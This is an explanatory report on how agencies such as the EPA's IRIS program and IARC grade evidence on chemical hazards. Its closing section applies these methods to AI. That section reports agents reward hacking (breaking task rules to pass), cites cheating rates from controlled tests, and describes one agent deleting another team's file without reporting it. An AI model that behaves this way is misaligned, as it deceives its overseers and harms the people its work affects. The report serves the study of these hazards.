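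The 2011 committee ended its report with a "roadmap" for the whole program. It wanted assessors to publish their search terms and reasons for including or excluding studies. It reproduced a chart from a review of a lung drug as a model, showing how the reviewers narrowed 3,153 articles to 11. It also asked for standard tables of results, a common template for judging studies, and an explanation of which considerations had influenced the assessors' judgment. The committee noted that the EPA's 2009 reform plan had six steps for reviewing a draft but little information on how to write one.

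After Congress told the EPA to follow the 2011 advice, the next committee's report, *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (National Research Council, 2014), found substantial improvement. It recommended that the program adopt full systematic review, with a protocol for each major assessment and a single handbook for staff. It also recommended that assessors set out their case for or against a hazard in a structured narrative and consider who paid for each study when rating bias. The report noted that reviewers can draw firm conclusions about cause without mechanistic evidence if the human or animal studies are strong and consistent.

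A third committee reviewed the program's progress in 2018. It judged that the program's way of combining evidence matched the best current practice, including the National Toxicology Program's. The handbook was still unfinished at the time, and the EPA released it in 2020.

The National Academies' *Review of U.S. EPA's ORD Staff Handbook for Developing IRIS Assessments* (2022) called the handbook's methods a possible model for other EPA programs. A year earlier, another committee had told the EPA's TSCA office to give up its numerical scores. The 2022 review found, however, that the handbook used "synthesis" and "integration" almost interchangeably, described the role of mechanistic evidence differently in different chapters, and applied the word "protocol" to as many as three kinds of document. The committee recommended that the EPA hire a professional editor, publish a dated, unalterable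 version of its planned methods before each assessment, and stop excluding studies because of their quality ratings.

The EPA issued a revised handbook in December 2022. The National Academies later wrote that the handbook included the committee's recommendations, but it didn't include all of them. According to a 2025 policy brief from the San Francisco team behind the Navigation Guide, assessors still excluded studies with the worst rating and did not treat funding as a source of bias. The brief called the rest of the IRIS approach the best current practice for reviewing chemicals and recommended it for the whole agency.

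### How assessors reached a conclusion

Under the handbook, at least two reviewers rated each study for each outcome as high, medium or low confidence, or as "uninformative". They generally did not use low-confidence studies as primary sources, and they dropped the uninformative ones.

IRIS assessors then judged the human and the animal evidence separately. They considered bias and sensitivity, consistency, the effect's size, precision and biological plausibility, whether it grew with dose, and whether related findings fitted together. The human and the animal evidence each received one of five ratings: robust, moderate, slight, indeterminate, or compelling evidence of no effect.

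Finally, they combined the two streams and any mechanistic evidence into one of five conclusions, which correspond roughly to OHAT's:

| IRIS conclusion | Closest OHAT conclusion |
|---|---|
| Evidence demonstrates that the chemical causes the effect | Known hazard |
| Evidence indicates that it likely causes the effect | Presumed hazard |
| Evidence suggests that it may cause the effect | Suspected hazard |
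| Evidence is inadequate | Not classifiable |
| Strong evidence supports no effect | Not identified as a hazard |

OHAT's reviewers start from a level set by study design and look up the label in a matrix. IRIS assessors used what the EPA called "guided expert judgment" and wrote out their reasons. They also applied the scale to cancer. The IRIS method was more flexible but harder to reproduce, and the 2022 committee asked the EPA to justify the rating assessors started from. Neither scale has a label for moderate confidence that a chemical is safe.

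In several protocols, IRIS staff had tried a three-category scale: sufficient evidence of a hazard, insufficient evidence, and sufficient evidence that a hazard is unlikely. The 2022 committee saw no strong scientific reason to prefer either this scale or the five-category one. Three categories might produce fewer disagreements, but with five a regulator can see whether the EPA thinks a hazard is proven or only probable.

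Mechanistic evidence could strengthen a conclusion, but the National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Its Long-Awaited IRIS Handbook* reports that conflicting or insufficient mechanistic evidence did not change how assessors interpreted the human and animal studies. This rule mattered greatly for formaldehyde and leukemia.

### Formaldehyde again, 2012 to 2024

The EPA began revising its formaldehyde assessment in 2012 and finished a new draft in 2017 but suspended work on it in 2018. Former officials told reporters that the finished draft linked formaldehyde to myeloid leukemia, a cancer of blood-forming cells, while the agency was saying in court that no shareable version existed. The Intercept's *Formaldehyde Causes Leukemia, According to EPA Assessment Suppressed by Trump Officials* quotes Jennifer McPartland of the Environmental Defense Fund calling the finding "huge, regardless of what the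 value is".

Work resumed in 2021, and the EPA released the draft in April 2022. In it, the EPA concluded that the evidence demonstrates that inhaled formaldehyde causes nasopharyngeal cancer, sinonasal cancer (in the nasal cavity and sinuses) and myeloid leukemia. The 2011 committee had criticized the first draft for grouping many unrelated blood cancers, and this time the EPA assessed specific diagnoses.

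The National Academies' *Review of EPA's 2022 Draft Formaldehyde Assessment* (2023) found that the available evidence supported the draft's hazard conclusions for cancer and for other effects such as asthma. However, the committee criticized the documentation. The EPA had not prepared specific protocols, and for several outcomes the committee struggled to determine how assessors had rated the studies. Reviewers had asked the agency in 2011 to shorten an earlier draft of about 1,000 pages, but the 2022 draft was 2,040 pages long, including its appendices and overview.

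The committee also found technical faults in the toxicity values. It told the EPA not to fit a dose-response model with as many adjustable parameters as there are data points. Such a model can usually be made to pass through every point, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right. Like its predecessor, this committee checked whether the EPA had used sound methods to reach its conclusions from the evidence it presented, and did not assess formaldehyde's hazards independently.

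The American Chemistry Council used the report to attack the draft on behalf of the chemical industry. Its *NASEM Excerpts of Key Critiques* (2023) quoted the passages on missing protocols and suggested that the assessment was not the "best available science". The complaint about method is fair, but the same committee had found the conclusions supported. The council also disputed the leukemia finding on a web page, *The truth about formaldehyde*, which cites more than 30 peer-reviewed studies from 2010 onward as proof that the chemical doesn't cause the disease.

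The missing mechanism is the industry's best scientific argument. The EPA's rule about mechanistic evidence makes sense when nobody has looked for a mechanism, but here researchers had looked and found that inhaled formaldehyde mostly stays in the nose, which is some evidence against an effect in the marrow. That evidence isn't decisive, because irritation or inflammation in the nose might affect the rest of the body indirectly, and highly exposed people do show genetic damage in their blood cells. IARC and the National Toxicology Program had already classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, and IARC had linked it to leukemia.

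The EPA published the final assessment in August 2024, 14 years after the first draft. AIHA's *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024), a notice from an association of occupational health specialists, reports the same three cancers and a reference concentration of 7 µg/m³. According to E&E News' *EPA doubles down on link between formaldehyde and cancer*, the thresholds were the same as in the 2022 draft.

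The EPA proposed to stop using the toxicity values after about 16 months. In December 2025, under a new administration, its chemicals office issued a draft that would replace them with a limit based on irritation of the eyes, nose and throat. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that the draft would allow higher exposures for workers and remove five uses of formaldehyde from the list of unreasonable risks to workers who inhale it. The EPA argued that preventing irritation would also protect people from cancer. It cited two advisory committees that had doubted whether the IRIS values met the standards of TSCA, according to Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*.

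The dispute is about whether there is a dose of formaldehyde below which it causes no cancer. There may be one if tumors arise only after formaldehyde has injured the lining of the nose. A European Union committee took this view while accepting that formaldehyde is a human cancer hazard. A unit risk instead assumes that every extra microgram adds a little risk. The 2011 committee had wanted the EPA to calculate the risk both ways and compare the results. The argument for a threshold is stronger for nasal cancer than for leukemia, since nobody knows how formaldehyde would cause leukemia or whether the process starts with irritation.

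### The end of the program

In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked the EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, to stop regulators from relying on IRIS. In July Zeldin announced the closure of the Office of Research and Development, which housed the program. Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* quotes H. Christopher Frey, who ran that office under President Biden, accusing industry of fighting "a proxy war over the policy by attacking the science". The EPA reassigned most of the program's scientists and did not publish an assessment of PFNA, a relative of PFOA, that IRIS staff had finished in April 2025.

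In an April 27, 2026 memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi moved hazard identification and dose-response assessment to the offices that write rules on air, water, chemicals and waste (Fotouhi, 2026). He told those offices to review their past use of IRIS assessments, of which ProPublica counts more than 500, and encouraged states and other outside users to do the same. The assessments stay online with a disclaimer that the values are not necessarily meant as regulatory levels.

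Fotouhi's first reason was that IRIS staff had combined cautious assumptions, as in the solvent example, until some "safe" levels fell far below what occurs in nature. The memo's example is ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment. In 2016 IRIS staff concluded that it was a more potent carcinogen than previously thought, and stricter rules followed. Critics said the resulting value was at least 10,000 times lower than the level in the human body.

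That comparison is a good reason to re-examine the value, but it doesn't prove the value wrong, because a unit risk is an estimate of the cancers that added exposure causes on top of any from natural levels. The memo also says that the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit exaggerated the value by up to fivefold. Correcting for that would only reduce the gap from 10,000-fold to 2,000-fold, so those two choices explain little of it.

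The second reason was that one IRIS value had to serve many laws. Assessors have to decide which people to protect, how much change in the body counts as harm, and how large the safety factors should be, and Fotouhi argued that the answers depend on what each law requires. Pesticide staff already did their own assessments. Other offices spent extra time reconciling IRIS values with their own rules, which delayed some standards. Fotouhi also wrote that some stakeholders said IRIS staff had been less inclined to consider evidence on how chemicals cause harm.

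Critics replied that the EPA had deliberately separated IRIS from the offices that write rules so that the people judging a chemical would have no stake in the result. Maria Doa of the Environmental Defense Fund, who spent more than 20 years on chemical regulation at the EPA, told ProPublica that the agency was adopting industry's talking points. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and the EPA, expected companies to cite the memo against any permit or rule that relied on an IRIS number. ProPublica also reported that Fotouhi used to represent Medline, which uses ethylene oxide. The EPA said that Fotouhi had met all ethics obligations, and that any change to a standard or permit would require a process with public participation.

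### Which product the objections concern

Most of the complaints about IRIS concern its toxicity values:

| Objection | Product in dispute |
|---|---|
| Stacked assumptions make "safe" levels too low | Toxicity value |
| One number can't suit every law | Toxicity value |
| A limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer | Toxicity value |
| Formaldehyde does not cause leukemia | Hazard conclusion |
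| Assessors published no protocol and explained their ratings poorly | Both |

The memo contains no claim that any hazard conclusion is wrong, and its list of judgments that should vary from law to law consists almost entirely of dose-response choices. A regulator might reasonably use a larger safety factor for drinking water than for a factory floor, but whether formaldehyde can cause leukemia doesn't depend on which law the EPA is applying. The agency could have answered most of these objections by keeping a shared set of hazard conclusions and letting each office derive its own values, but it moved both jobs to the offices.

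Targ and colleagues write that the change could lead to different standards within the EPA, and note that the memo contains neither a new method nor replacement values. The new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions is responsible for coordinating the offices. Political appointees in the administrator's office supervise it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026).

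## IARC's cancer classifications and the confusion of hazard with risk

The EPA's IRIS program published hazard conclusions and toxicity values side by side. IARC publishes only hazard conclusions. Its working groups judge how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, and leave others to work out how many cancers it causes at a given dose. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026), a notice on a trade site, counts the results so far:

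| Group | Meaning | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 498 |

Many people read this list as a ranking of danger. IARC (2019) tried to prevent that when it last revised the Preamble, which contains its rules. IARC stated that the groups rank evidence, not risk, and changed the title of the series from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards".

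### Who decides

IARC recruits a new working group for each volume. Most members have published research on the agent or on people's exposure to it, and nobody with a conflict of interest can be a member. An expert with a conflict but also knowledge the group needs can attend as an "invited specialist", who may help describe the exposure but not the cancer data. Health agencies and industry can send observers. *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* (Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues, 2015) lists one from the North American meat industry at the meeting on meat. IARC staff search the literature and explain the Preamble, but have no say in the classification.

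Members of an IARC working group draft summaries of the studies before meeting in Lyon for about eight days. Subgroups on exposure, human cancer, animal cancer and mechanisms each agree on a text, and the whole group then reviews all the texts. Someone with no connection to a study must lead its discussion. The group aims for consensus, meaning broad agreement rather than unanimity, and may publish a minority's reasoning.

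The active researchers IARC chooses may be judging a literature they helped to write. IARC responds that decades of meetings have shown nearly all of them to be objective. That is IARC's own assessment, but specialists would probably notice faults in the exposure data that outsiders would miss.

### How the group labels each stream

The group gives the evidence from human studies one of four labels, which the Navigation Guide's developers later adapted: "sufficient", "limited", "inadequate" or "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". As in the Guide, the evidence is "sufficient" rather than "limited" if the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.

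The same four labels apply to animal studies, with more concrete criteria. Evidence is normally "sufficient" if the agent causes cancer in two species, in two independent studies of one species, or in both sexes of one species in a single well-run study. A single study in one sex is enough only if the tumors are striking, for example very rare or unusually early. Evidence is "limited" if, say, the agent causes only benign tumors.

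Mechanistic evidence can be strong, limited or inadequate. To organize it, the group looks for ten "key characteristics" that Martyn Smith and colleagues drew in 2016 from the carcinogens already in Group 1. An agent may have one or several of them:

1. It is electrophilic, meaning that it (or a substance the body turns it into) reacts readily with molecules such as DNA.
2. It damages genes.
3. It alters DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
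4. It causes epigenetic changes, which affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence.
5. It causes oxidative stress.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
8. It acts through the body's receptors, for example by mimicking a hormone.
9. It makes cells immortal, so that they keep dividing.
10. It alters cell growth, cell death or the supply of nutrients.

The list comes from known carcinogens, so it doesn't show how often harmless substances have the same traits. Suppose 20 of 100 suspect chemicals cause cancer, and 18 of those 20 cause oxidative stress, as do 40 of the 80 harmless ones. A chemical that causes oxidative stress would then have an 18 in 58 chance of being a carcinogen, or 31%, up from 20%. The Preamble therefore warns against relying on oxidative stress alone.

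Mechanistic evidence counts most if it comes from exposed people, less if from human cells or tissues, and least if from other experimental systems. It can also weigh against a classification if it shows that an agent causes tumors in animals by a process that doesn't occur in people. Working groups will probably depend more on mechanistic evidence in future. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) notes that researchers are running fewer conventional cancer tests on animals.

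### The combination table

The group then looks up the three labels in the Preamble's table:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or experimental systems, limited, or inadequate | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
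| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited, or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism doesn't operate in people | 2B |
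| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism doesn't operate in people | 3 |
| Any other combination | | | 3 |

A small change in how evidence is graded can move an agent to a different group. IARC placed radiofrequency fields in Group 2B in 2011 based on limited human evidence, and they would move to 2A if a new working group accepted the disputed rat tumors as sufficient animal evidence. In exceptional cases, a working group may depart from the classification table if it explains why.

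Nearly half of the agents are in Group 3. Like OHAT's "not classifiable", this category covers both agents that researchers have barely studied and agents with conflicting results, so being in it doesn't mean that an agent is safe. If good studies have found no sign of cancer, the working group may add a sentence saying so, but the agent stays in Group 3.

### Why IARC doesn't use GRADE

IARC's working groups discuss each study's design, bias and exposure data, note its strengths and weaknesses, and choose a label for the evidence as a whole. They don't rate evidence up or down from a starting level, as IARC's parent body, WHO, does with GRADE.

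The argument for GRADE is that it lets readers see where a judgment was made. IARC's line between "sufficient" and "limited" human evidence, which often decides between Group 1 and Group 2A, depends on the words "reasonable confidence". If two working groups drew that line in different places, a reader might struggle to find where their judgments differed. With GRADE, the reader could see that one group had rated the evidence down a level for bias and the other hadn't.

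The argument against GRADE is that it can undervalue the kind of evidence cancer researchers usually have. In 2015 IARC's group found that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raised the risk of colorectal (bowel) cancer by about 18%. It rated the human evidence "sufficient", although that increase is far short of the doubling that usually leads to an upgrade in GRADE. In 2019 NutriRECS, a panel that included Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, rated the evidence on processed meat as low-certainty and suggested that adults keep eating their current amount.

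NutriRECS asked how much a person could expect to gain by eating less meat, and also considered how much people enjoy it, while IARC asked whether processed meat can cause cancer at all. For IARC's question, a small but consistent increase in risk, backed by a plausible mechanism, is more persuasive than its GRADE rating would indicate. IARC could keep its approach and still adopt the best feature of GRADE by publishing a short explanation of why it ruled out each kind of bias.

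### Processed meat and tobacco

The meat classification also caused the most famous misreading of the groups. *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (October 2015), an announcement by the international cancer organization UICC, reported that 22 experts from ten countries had put red meat in Group 2A, based on limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence. They put processed meat, such as bacon and sausages, in Group 1 alongside tobacco. Kurt Straif, who then ran the monographs program, told IARC (2015) that the Group 1 classification was mainly because of strong evidence on colorectal cancer.

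Australia's agriculture minister called the report "a farce", and the North American Meat Institute said that IARC had "tortured the data", according to Medical Xpress (2015). The estimates of cancer deaths that IARC and WHO quoted at the time show how little the groups reveal about the size of a danger:

| Exposure | Group | Estimated cancer deaths a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | 1 | About 1 million |
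| Alcohol | 1 | 600,000 |
| Air pollution | 1 | More than 200,000 |
| Diets high in processed meat | 1 | 34,000 |
| Diets high in red meat | 2A | 50,000, if red meat causes cancer |

Tobacco causes about 29 times as many cancer deaths as processed meat. The last row comes from WHO's question-and-answer page *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat*. Red meat might cause more cancer deaths than processed meat even though it is in a lower group, because IARC groups agents by how sure its experts are that they cause cancer, not by how many deaths they cause.

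Death counts don't measure potency either, since they depend on how many people encounter the agent. Plutonium is in Group 1 but causes very few cancers because hardly anyone inhales it. For an individual, the increase in risk is a more useful measure. If 5 in 100 people would otherwise get colorectal cancer, eating 50 grams of processed meat a day would raise that to about 6 in 100. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten or more.

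### Glyphosate: a real disagreement

In March 2015 IARC put glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, in Group 2A. The working group found limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in humans; sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals; and strong evidence that it can damage genes and cause oxidative stress. The EPA reviewed glyphosate again in 2017 and 2019 and still concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA, according to a Supreme Court opinion quoted in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a commentary by the Atlantic Legal Foundation, an advocacy group on Monsanto's side.

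People often explain the difference by saying that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk. That explanation fits a joint panel of WHO and the UN's food agency, which concluded in 2016 that glyphosate in the diet is unlikely to cause cancer. A substance can be a hazard to people who spray it for 20 years and pose almost no risk to people who eat bread. The explanation fits the EPA less well, because "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is one of the labels the EPA uses for hazard identification. IARC performs the same step, so the two agencies do disagree.

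The choice of studies explains more of the disagreement between IARC and regulators. IARC normally considers only publicly available studies, while regulators also use unpublished reports that companies submit to them. In 2019 the economist Charles Benbrook, who has been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup, compared the tests for gene damage used by IARC and the EPA. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, of which 99% were negative. IARC relied mostly on published studies, of which 83 out of 118 were positive.

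Neither company studies nor the published literature is neutral, because companies have a stake in their results and journals are prone to publication bias. Under rules in place since 2019, IARC invites companies, through their regulators, to make unpublished studies public before a working group meets, with enough detail for the group to check them.

The agencies also interpret animal studies differently. Regulators discounted some tumors in the glyphosate experiments partly because earlier groups of untreated animals had similar tumor rates. Under its Preamble, IARC generally rejects that argument if the dosed animals had significantly more tumors than the controls in the same experiment.

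Benbrook also found that the two agencies considered different exposures. The EPA mostly considered pure glyphosate, in the amounts people get from food. IARC gave a lot of weight to tests of commercial mixtures such as Roundup, which contain other ingredients and are what farm workers come into contact with when they spray. It also included people who had been exposed at work.

Later studies of people haven't settled the matter. A study of about 54,000 American pesticide users, published in 2018, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which supports the regulators. A meta-analysis the next year included that study and still found a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not followed its own cancer guidelines when it concluded that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer.

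### The Roundup lawsuits

According to ABA Journal, the 2015 classification led more than 100,000 people with cancer, or their families, to sue Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, for failing to warn them. One plaintiff, John Durnell, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years. Legal Planet's *Roundup at the Supreme Court* (2026) traces his claim largely to IARC's conclusion. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million.

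On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 against Durnell. Hjelmaas describes the reasoning in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Federal law bars states from imposing labeling requirements that differ from the federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so a state court couldn't penalize Monsanto for leaving one out. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the true federal requirement is the general ban on misleading labels, which Missouri's law matches. The legal question was who controls the label, so the Court did not have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

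The ruling blocked the main argument in the lawsuits. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that in October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, in a case about design defects, negligence and fraud. On November 20 a judge in St. Louis approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion, over as many as 21 years, to resolve most of the remaining claims and future ones. By then people had made about 200,000 claims. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and opponents of the settlement can still appeal.

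Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, how old they were at diagnosis and how severe the disease is. The Group 2A classification does not depend on any of these factors. Even a Group 1 classification would show only that an agent can cause cancer, and a patient would still have to show that it probably caused theirs.

### Aspartame: two answers on one day

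On July 14, 2023, two expert bodies published their conclusions on aspartame, a sweetener in diet drinks. IARC put it in Group 2B, based on limited evidence from studies of people (for liver cancer), animals and biological mechanisms. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the level set in 1981.

The 1981 committee started from a dose of 4,000 mg/kg a day, at which rats showed no long-term harm, and divided it by 100 for safety, which gave a limit of 40 mg/kg. A 70 kg adult can therefore have 2,800 mg of aspartame a day, the amount in 9 to 14 cans of diet soda at 200 to 300 mg a can.

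IARC and JECFA were partly judging the same studies of aspartame, and their judgments were closer than the headlines made them look. The usual explanation for their different results is again that IARC judged hazard and JECFA judged risk, which makes the results formally compatible. But the human evidence for liver cancer came from three studies of people who drank ordinary amounts of sweetened drinks, almost all of them consuming well below 2,800 mg of aspartame a day. If those studies had found a real effect, the acceptable intake would be too high. JECFA kept that intake because it did not find the link convincing, whereas IARC's group thought a causal link credible but unproven.

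### The 2026 procedure

IARC addresses such conflicts through a written procedure for working with WHO. Its Governing Council, which represents the member countries, endorsed an interim version in 2018. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) describes the new version.

Before IARC announces which agents it will evaluate, WHO gets three weeks to comment. WHO can ask IARC to withdraw an agent if WHO has just assessed its risk or is about to, and if it thinks that an IARC evaluation would add nothing, such as new data or another route of exposure. IARC's director makes the final decision. After that, the two organizations choose one of three ways to publicize the result:

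| Scenario | When they use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, led by IARC | No special reason for publicity | IARC posts material online and doesn't approach the media |
| Enhanced, led by IARC | They expect media interest, or the result matters to a wide public | IARC issues a press release and may hold a press conference; WHO has five working days to comment on drafts, and silence counts as agreement |
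| Joint | WHO's risk assessment is ready or imminent | Both organizations agree on the messages, the timing and the spokespeople |

The Council considered the procedure on May 28, 2026. According to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026), the United States said it was not prepared to adopt the procedure and asked for another year. It argued that JECFA and similar committees have the primary role in food safety, including cancer, and that IARC shouldn't duplicate their work. It also feared that the public would mistake IARC's announcements for conclusions about risk. Belgium supported the procedure but warned that the new communication rules should not limit IARC's freedom to publish its findings.

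IARC had asked the Council to endorse the text. The Council did not reach a consensus, so the chair offered a weaker resolution, in which the Council "takes note of the progress made", and it passed. The 2018 version is therefore the last one the Council has endorsed.

The American complaint about duplication is strongest for an agent like aspartame, which most people encounter only in food and medicines, and weaker for a pesticide. JECFA and its sister committee on pesticide residues consider what people eat, so neither would assess the cancer risk to workers who make or spray a pesticide.

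### Can better communication cure the confusion?

Some of the confusion is simple misreading, which a good press release can reduce but not always prevent. In 2015, ecancer's *IARC classifies processed meats as carcinogenic* carried a cancer charity's advice that an occasional bacon roll "isn't going to do much harm" and that smoking is by far the bigger risk. IARC's own announcement included death estimates for both meat and tobacco, but an uproar still followed, and WHO issued a clarification three days after the announcement.

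Under the 2018 procedure, both aspartame results were released on the same day. But Reuters had reported the coming classification two weeks earlier, so until the release the public had only the more alarming result. The new timetable for enhanced publicity leaves 24 days between the end of a meeting and publication. Staff at WHO's headquarters and regional offices may learn the result during that time, which increases the chance of a leak.

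The procedure also doesn't change the names of the groups. According to the Preamble, "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance", but few newspaper readers will read it, and in ordinary English "probably carcinogenic" sounds like a forecast. Names that mentioned evidence, such as "strong evidence that it can cause cancer", would reduce the confusion more than a better timetable would. The procedure sets deadlines for press releases but doesn't require anyone to check whether readers understand them, so after eight years IARC and WHO can't say how much coordination has helped.

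A clearer press release would not have resolved the dispute over glyphosate, because the EPA and IARC understood each other's methods and still disagreed about the evidence. The lawyers who used the classification were not confused either, since a finding that Roundup can cause lymphoma helped their clients whatever the size of the risk. California requires warnings about chemicals on its list of carcinogens, and it added glyphosate in 2017 because of IARC's classification, without first deciding how much risk Roundup users run. A law triggered by a hazard classification will have the same effect however carefully IARC words its announcement.

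The public is most likely to understand an IARC hazard classification when a risk assessment already exists to compare it with. IARC will hold a meeting on lead and cadmium from October 19 to 26, 2027 (IARC, 2026). Both metals occur in food and JECFA has assessed both, so they would be good candidates for a joint announcement.

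## Applying the method to hazards of AI systems

People who assess AI systems share some of the toxicologist's problems. Customers often use a system before anyone outside the company has examined it closely, nobody would run a trial to see whether it injures them, and the evidence comes in several kinds that are hard to combine. Environmental health might therefore be a closer model for AI assessment than clinical medicine. Nobody seems to have published an argument for or against this comparison, and no specialist in either field has tested it.

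### What AI researchers have already borrowed

AI researchers have mostly borrowed methods from medicine and engineering. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the clinical trial to measure how AI systems affect people's performance. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of 2,289 studies on dividing work among AI models, applies GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. The reviewers gave any claim that one approach outperforms another a starting rating of "low", partly because researchers had chosen their own baselines, and the final ratings for these claims were all low or very low.

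*The AI risk repository* (2024) is a systematic review with a preregistered protocol, but its reviewers classified the risks that other documents describe and did not rate the evidence for them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies an engineering method to AI systems. Assessors search for hazards by working through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can act on its surroundings and the areas of life it affects. This can identify hazards that nobody has seen yet, whereas evidence grading starts once there is a stated hazard and some evidence about it.

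The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main international report, was written by more than 100 experts and describes the strength of evidence in words. It calls the evidence on emerging risks "uneven". It describes the evidence as robust for harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses, while for other risks the evidence comes from modeling, laboratory studies and theory. A GRADE reviewer would also rate the evidence for each outcome. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to summarize existing research every year. The resolution calls for evidence-based assessments but sets no scale for rating the evidence.

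### Which field is the closer model?

Clinical medicine is the better model when the question is how an AI system affects the people who use it. Researchers can give a tool to a random half of their volunteers, as they would a pill. It fits less well when the question is whether a system can do damage once thousands of people have put it to work. The evidence then resembles a toxicologist's:

| Evidence about AI | Counterpart in environmental health | Main weakness |
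|---|---|---|
| Records of real incidents | Epidemiology | Nobody controlled the conditions, and many incidents go unreported |
| Controlled tests of models | Animal experiments | A test may not resemble real work |
| Research into a model's internal workings | Mechanistic evidence | Knowing how a model works may not show what harm it will do |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is about building written arguments that a system is safe. It sorts evidence into seven kinds, three of which (operational, empirical and mechanistic) roughly match the rows of this table.

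Controlled tests of AI systems have one advantage over animal experiments. The model tested is often the one that customers use, so reviewers don't have to allow for a difference like that between rats and people. They still have to allow for the difference between a test and ordinary work.

Tests of AI models can also be very large. The National Toxicology Program's radiofrequency study had 90 male rats in each group, whereas Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. But those agents were copies of six models, and copies of a model probably resemble each other much as littermates do. Vaid's results can therefore be precise for those six models and still provide little evidence about other models.

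### Agents that cheat

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, for example by writing and running code. Some agents cheat by getting a task marked as done without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, links the problem to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model during training for reaching a goal. The model can learn to use a loophole if doing so also earns the reward.

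A PECO question about this hazard could look like this:

| Element | Cheating agents |
|---|---|
| Population | People and organizations that give work to AI agents, and outsiders whose computers the agents can reach |
| Exposure | Having an agent built on a 2026 model do the work |
| Comparator | Having people do the same work |
| Outcomes | (a) The agent breaks the rules of a task in order to pass it; (b) someone suffers harm as a result |

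Outcome (b) is the harm, and outcome (a) is a warning sign of it, as a weak antibody response is for infections. Most of the 2026 evidence is about outcome (a). The comparator is largely missing. Researchers have compared models with each other, and the same model under different instructions, but the main 2026 tests include no human comparison group, which is needed because people also cheat.

### The controlled tests

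In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it.

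The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores, though it can distinguish a cheating rate of 0.8% from one of 62.8%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating when it used an AI monitor to look for rule-breaking in its hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives cheating rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

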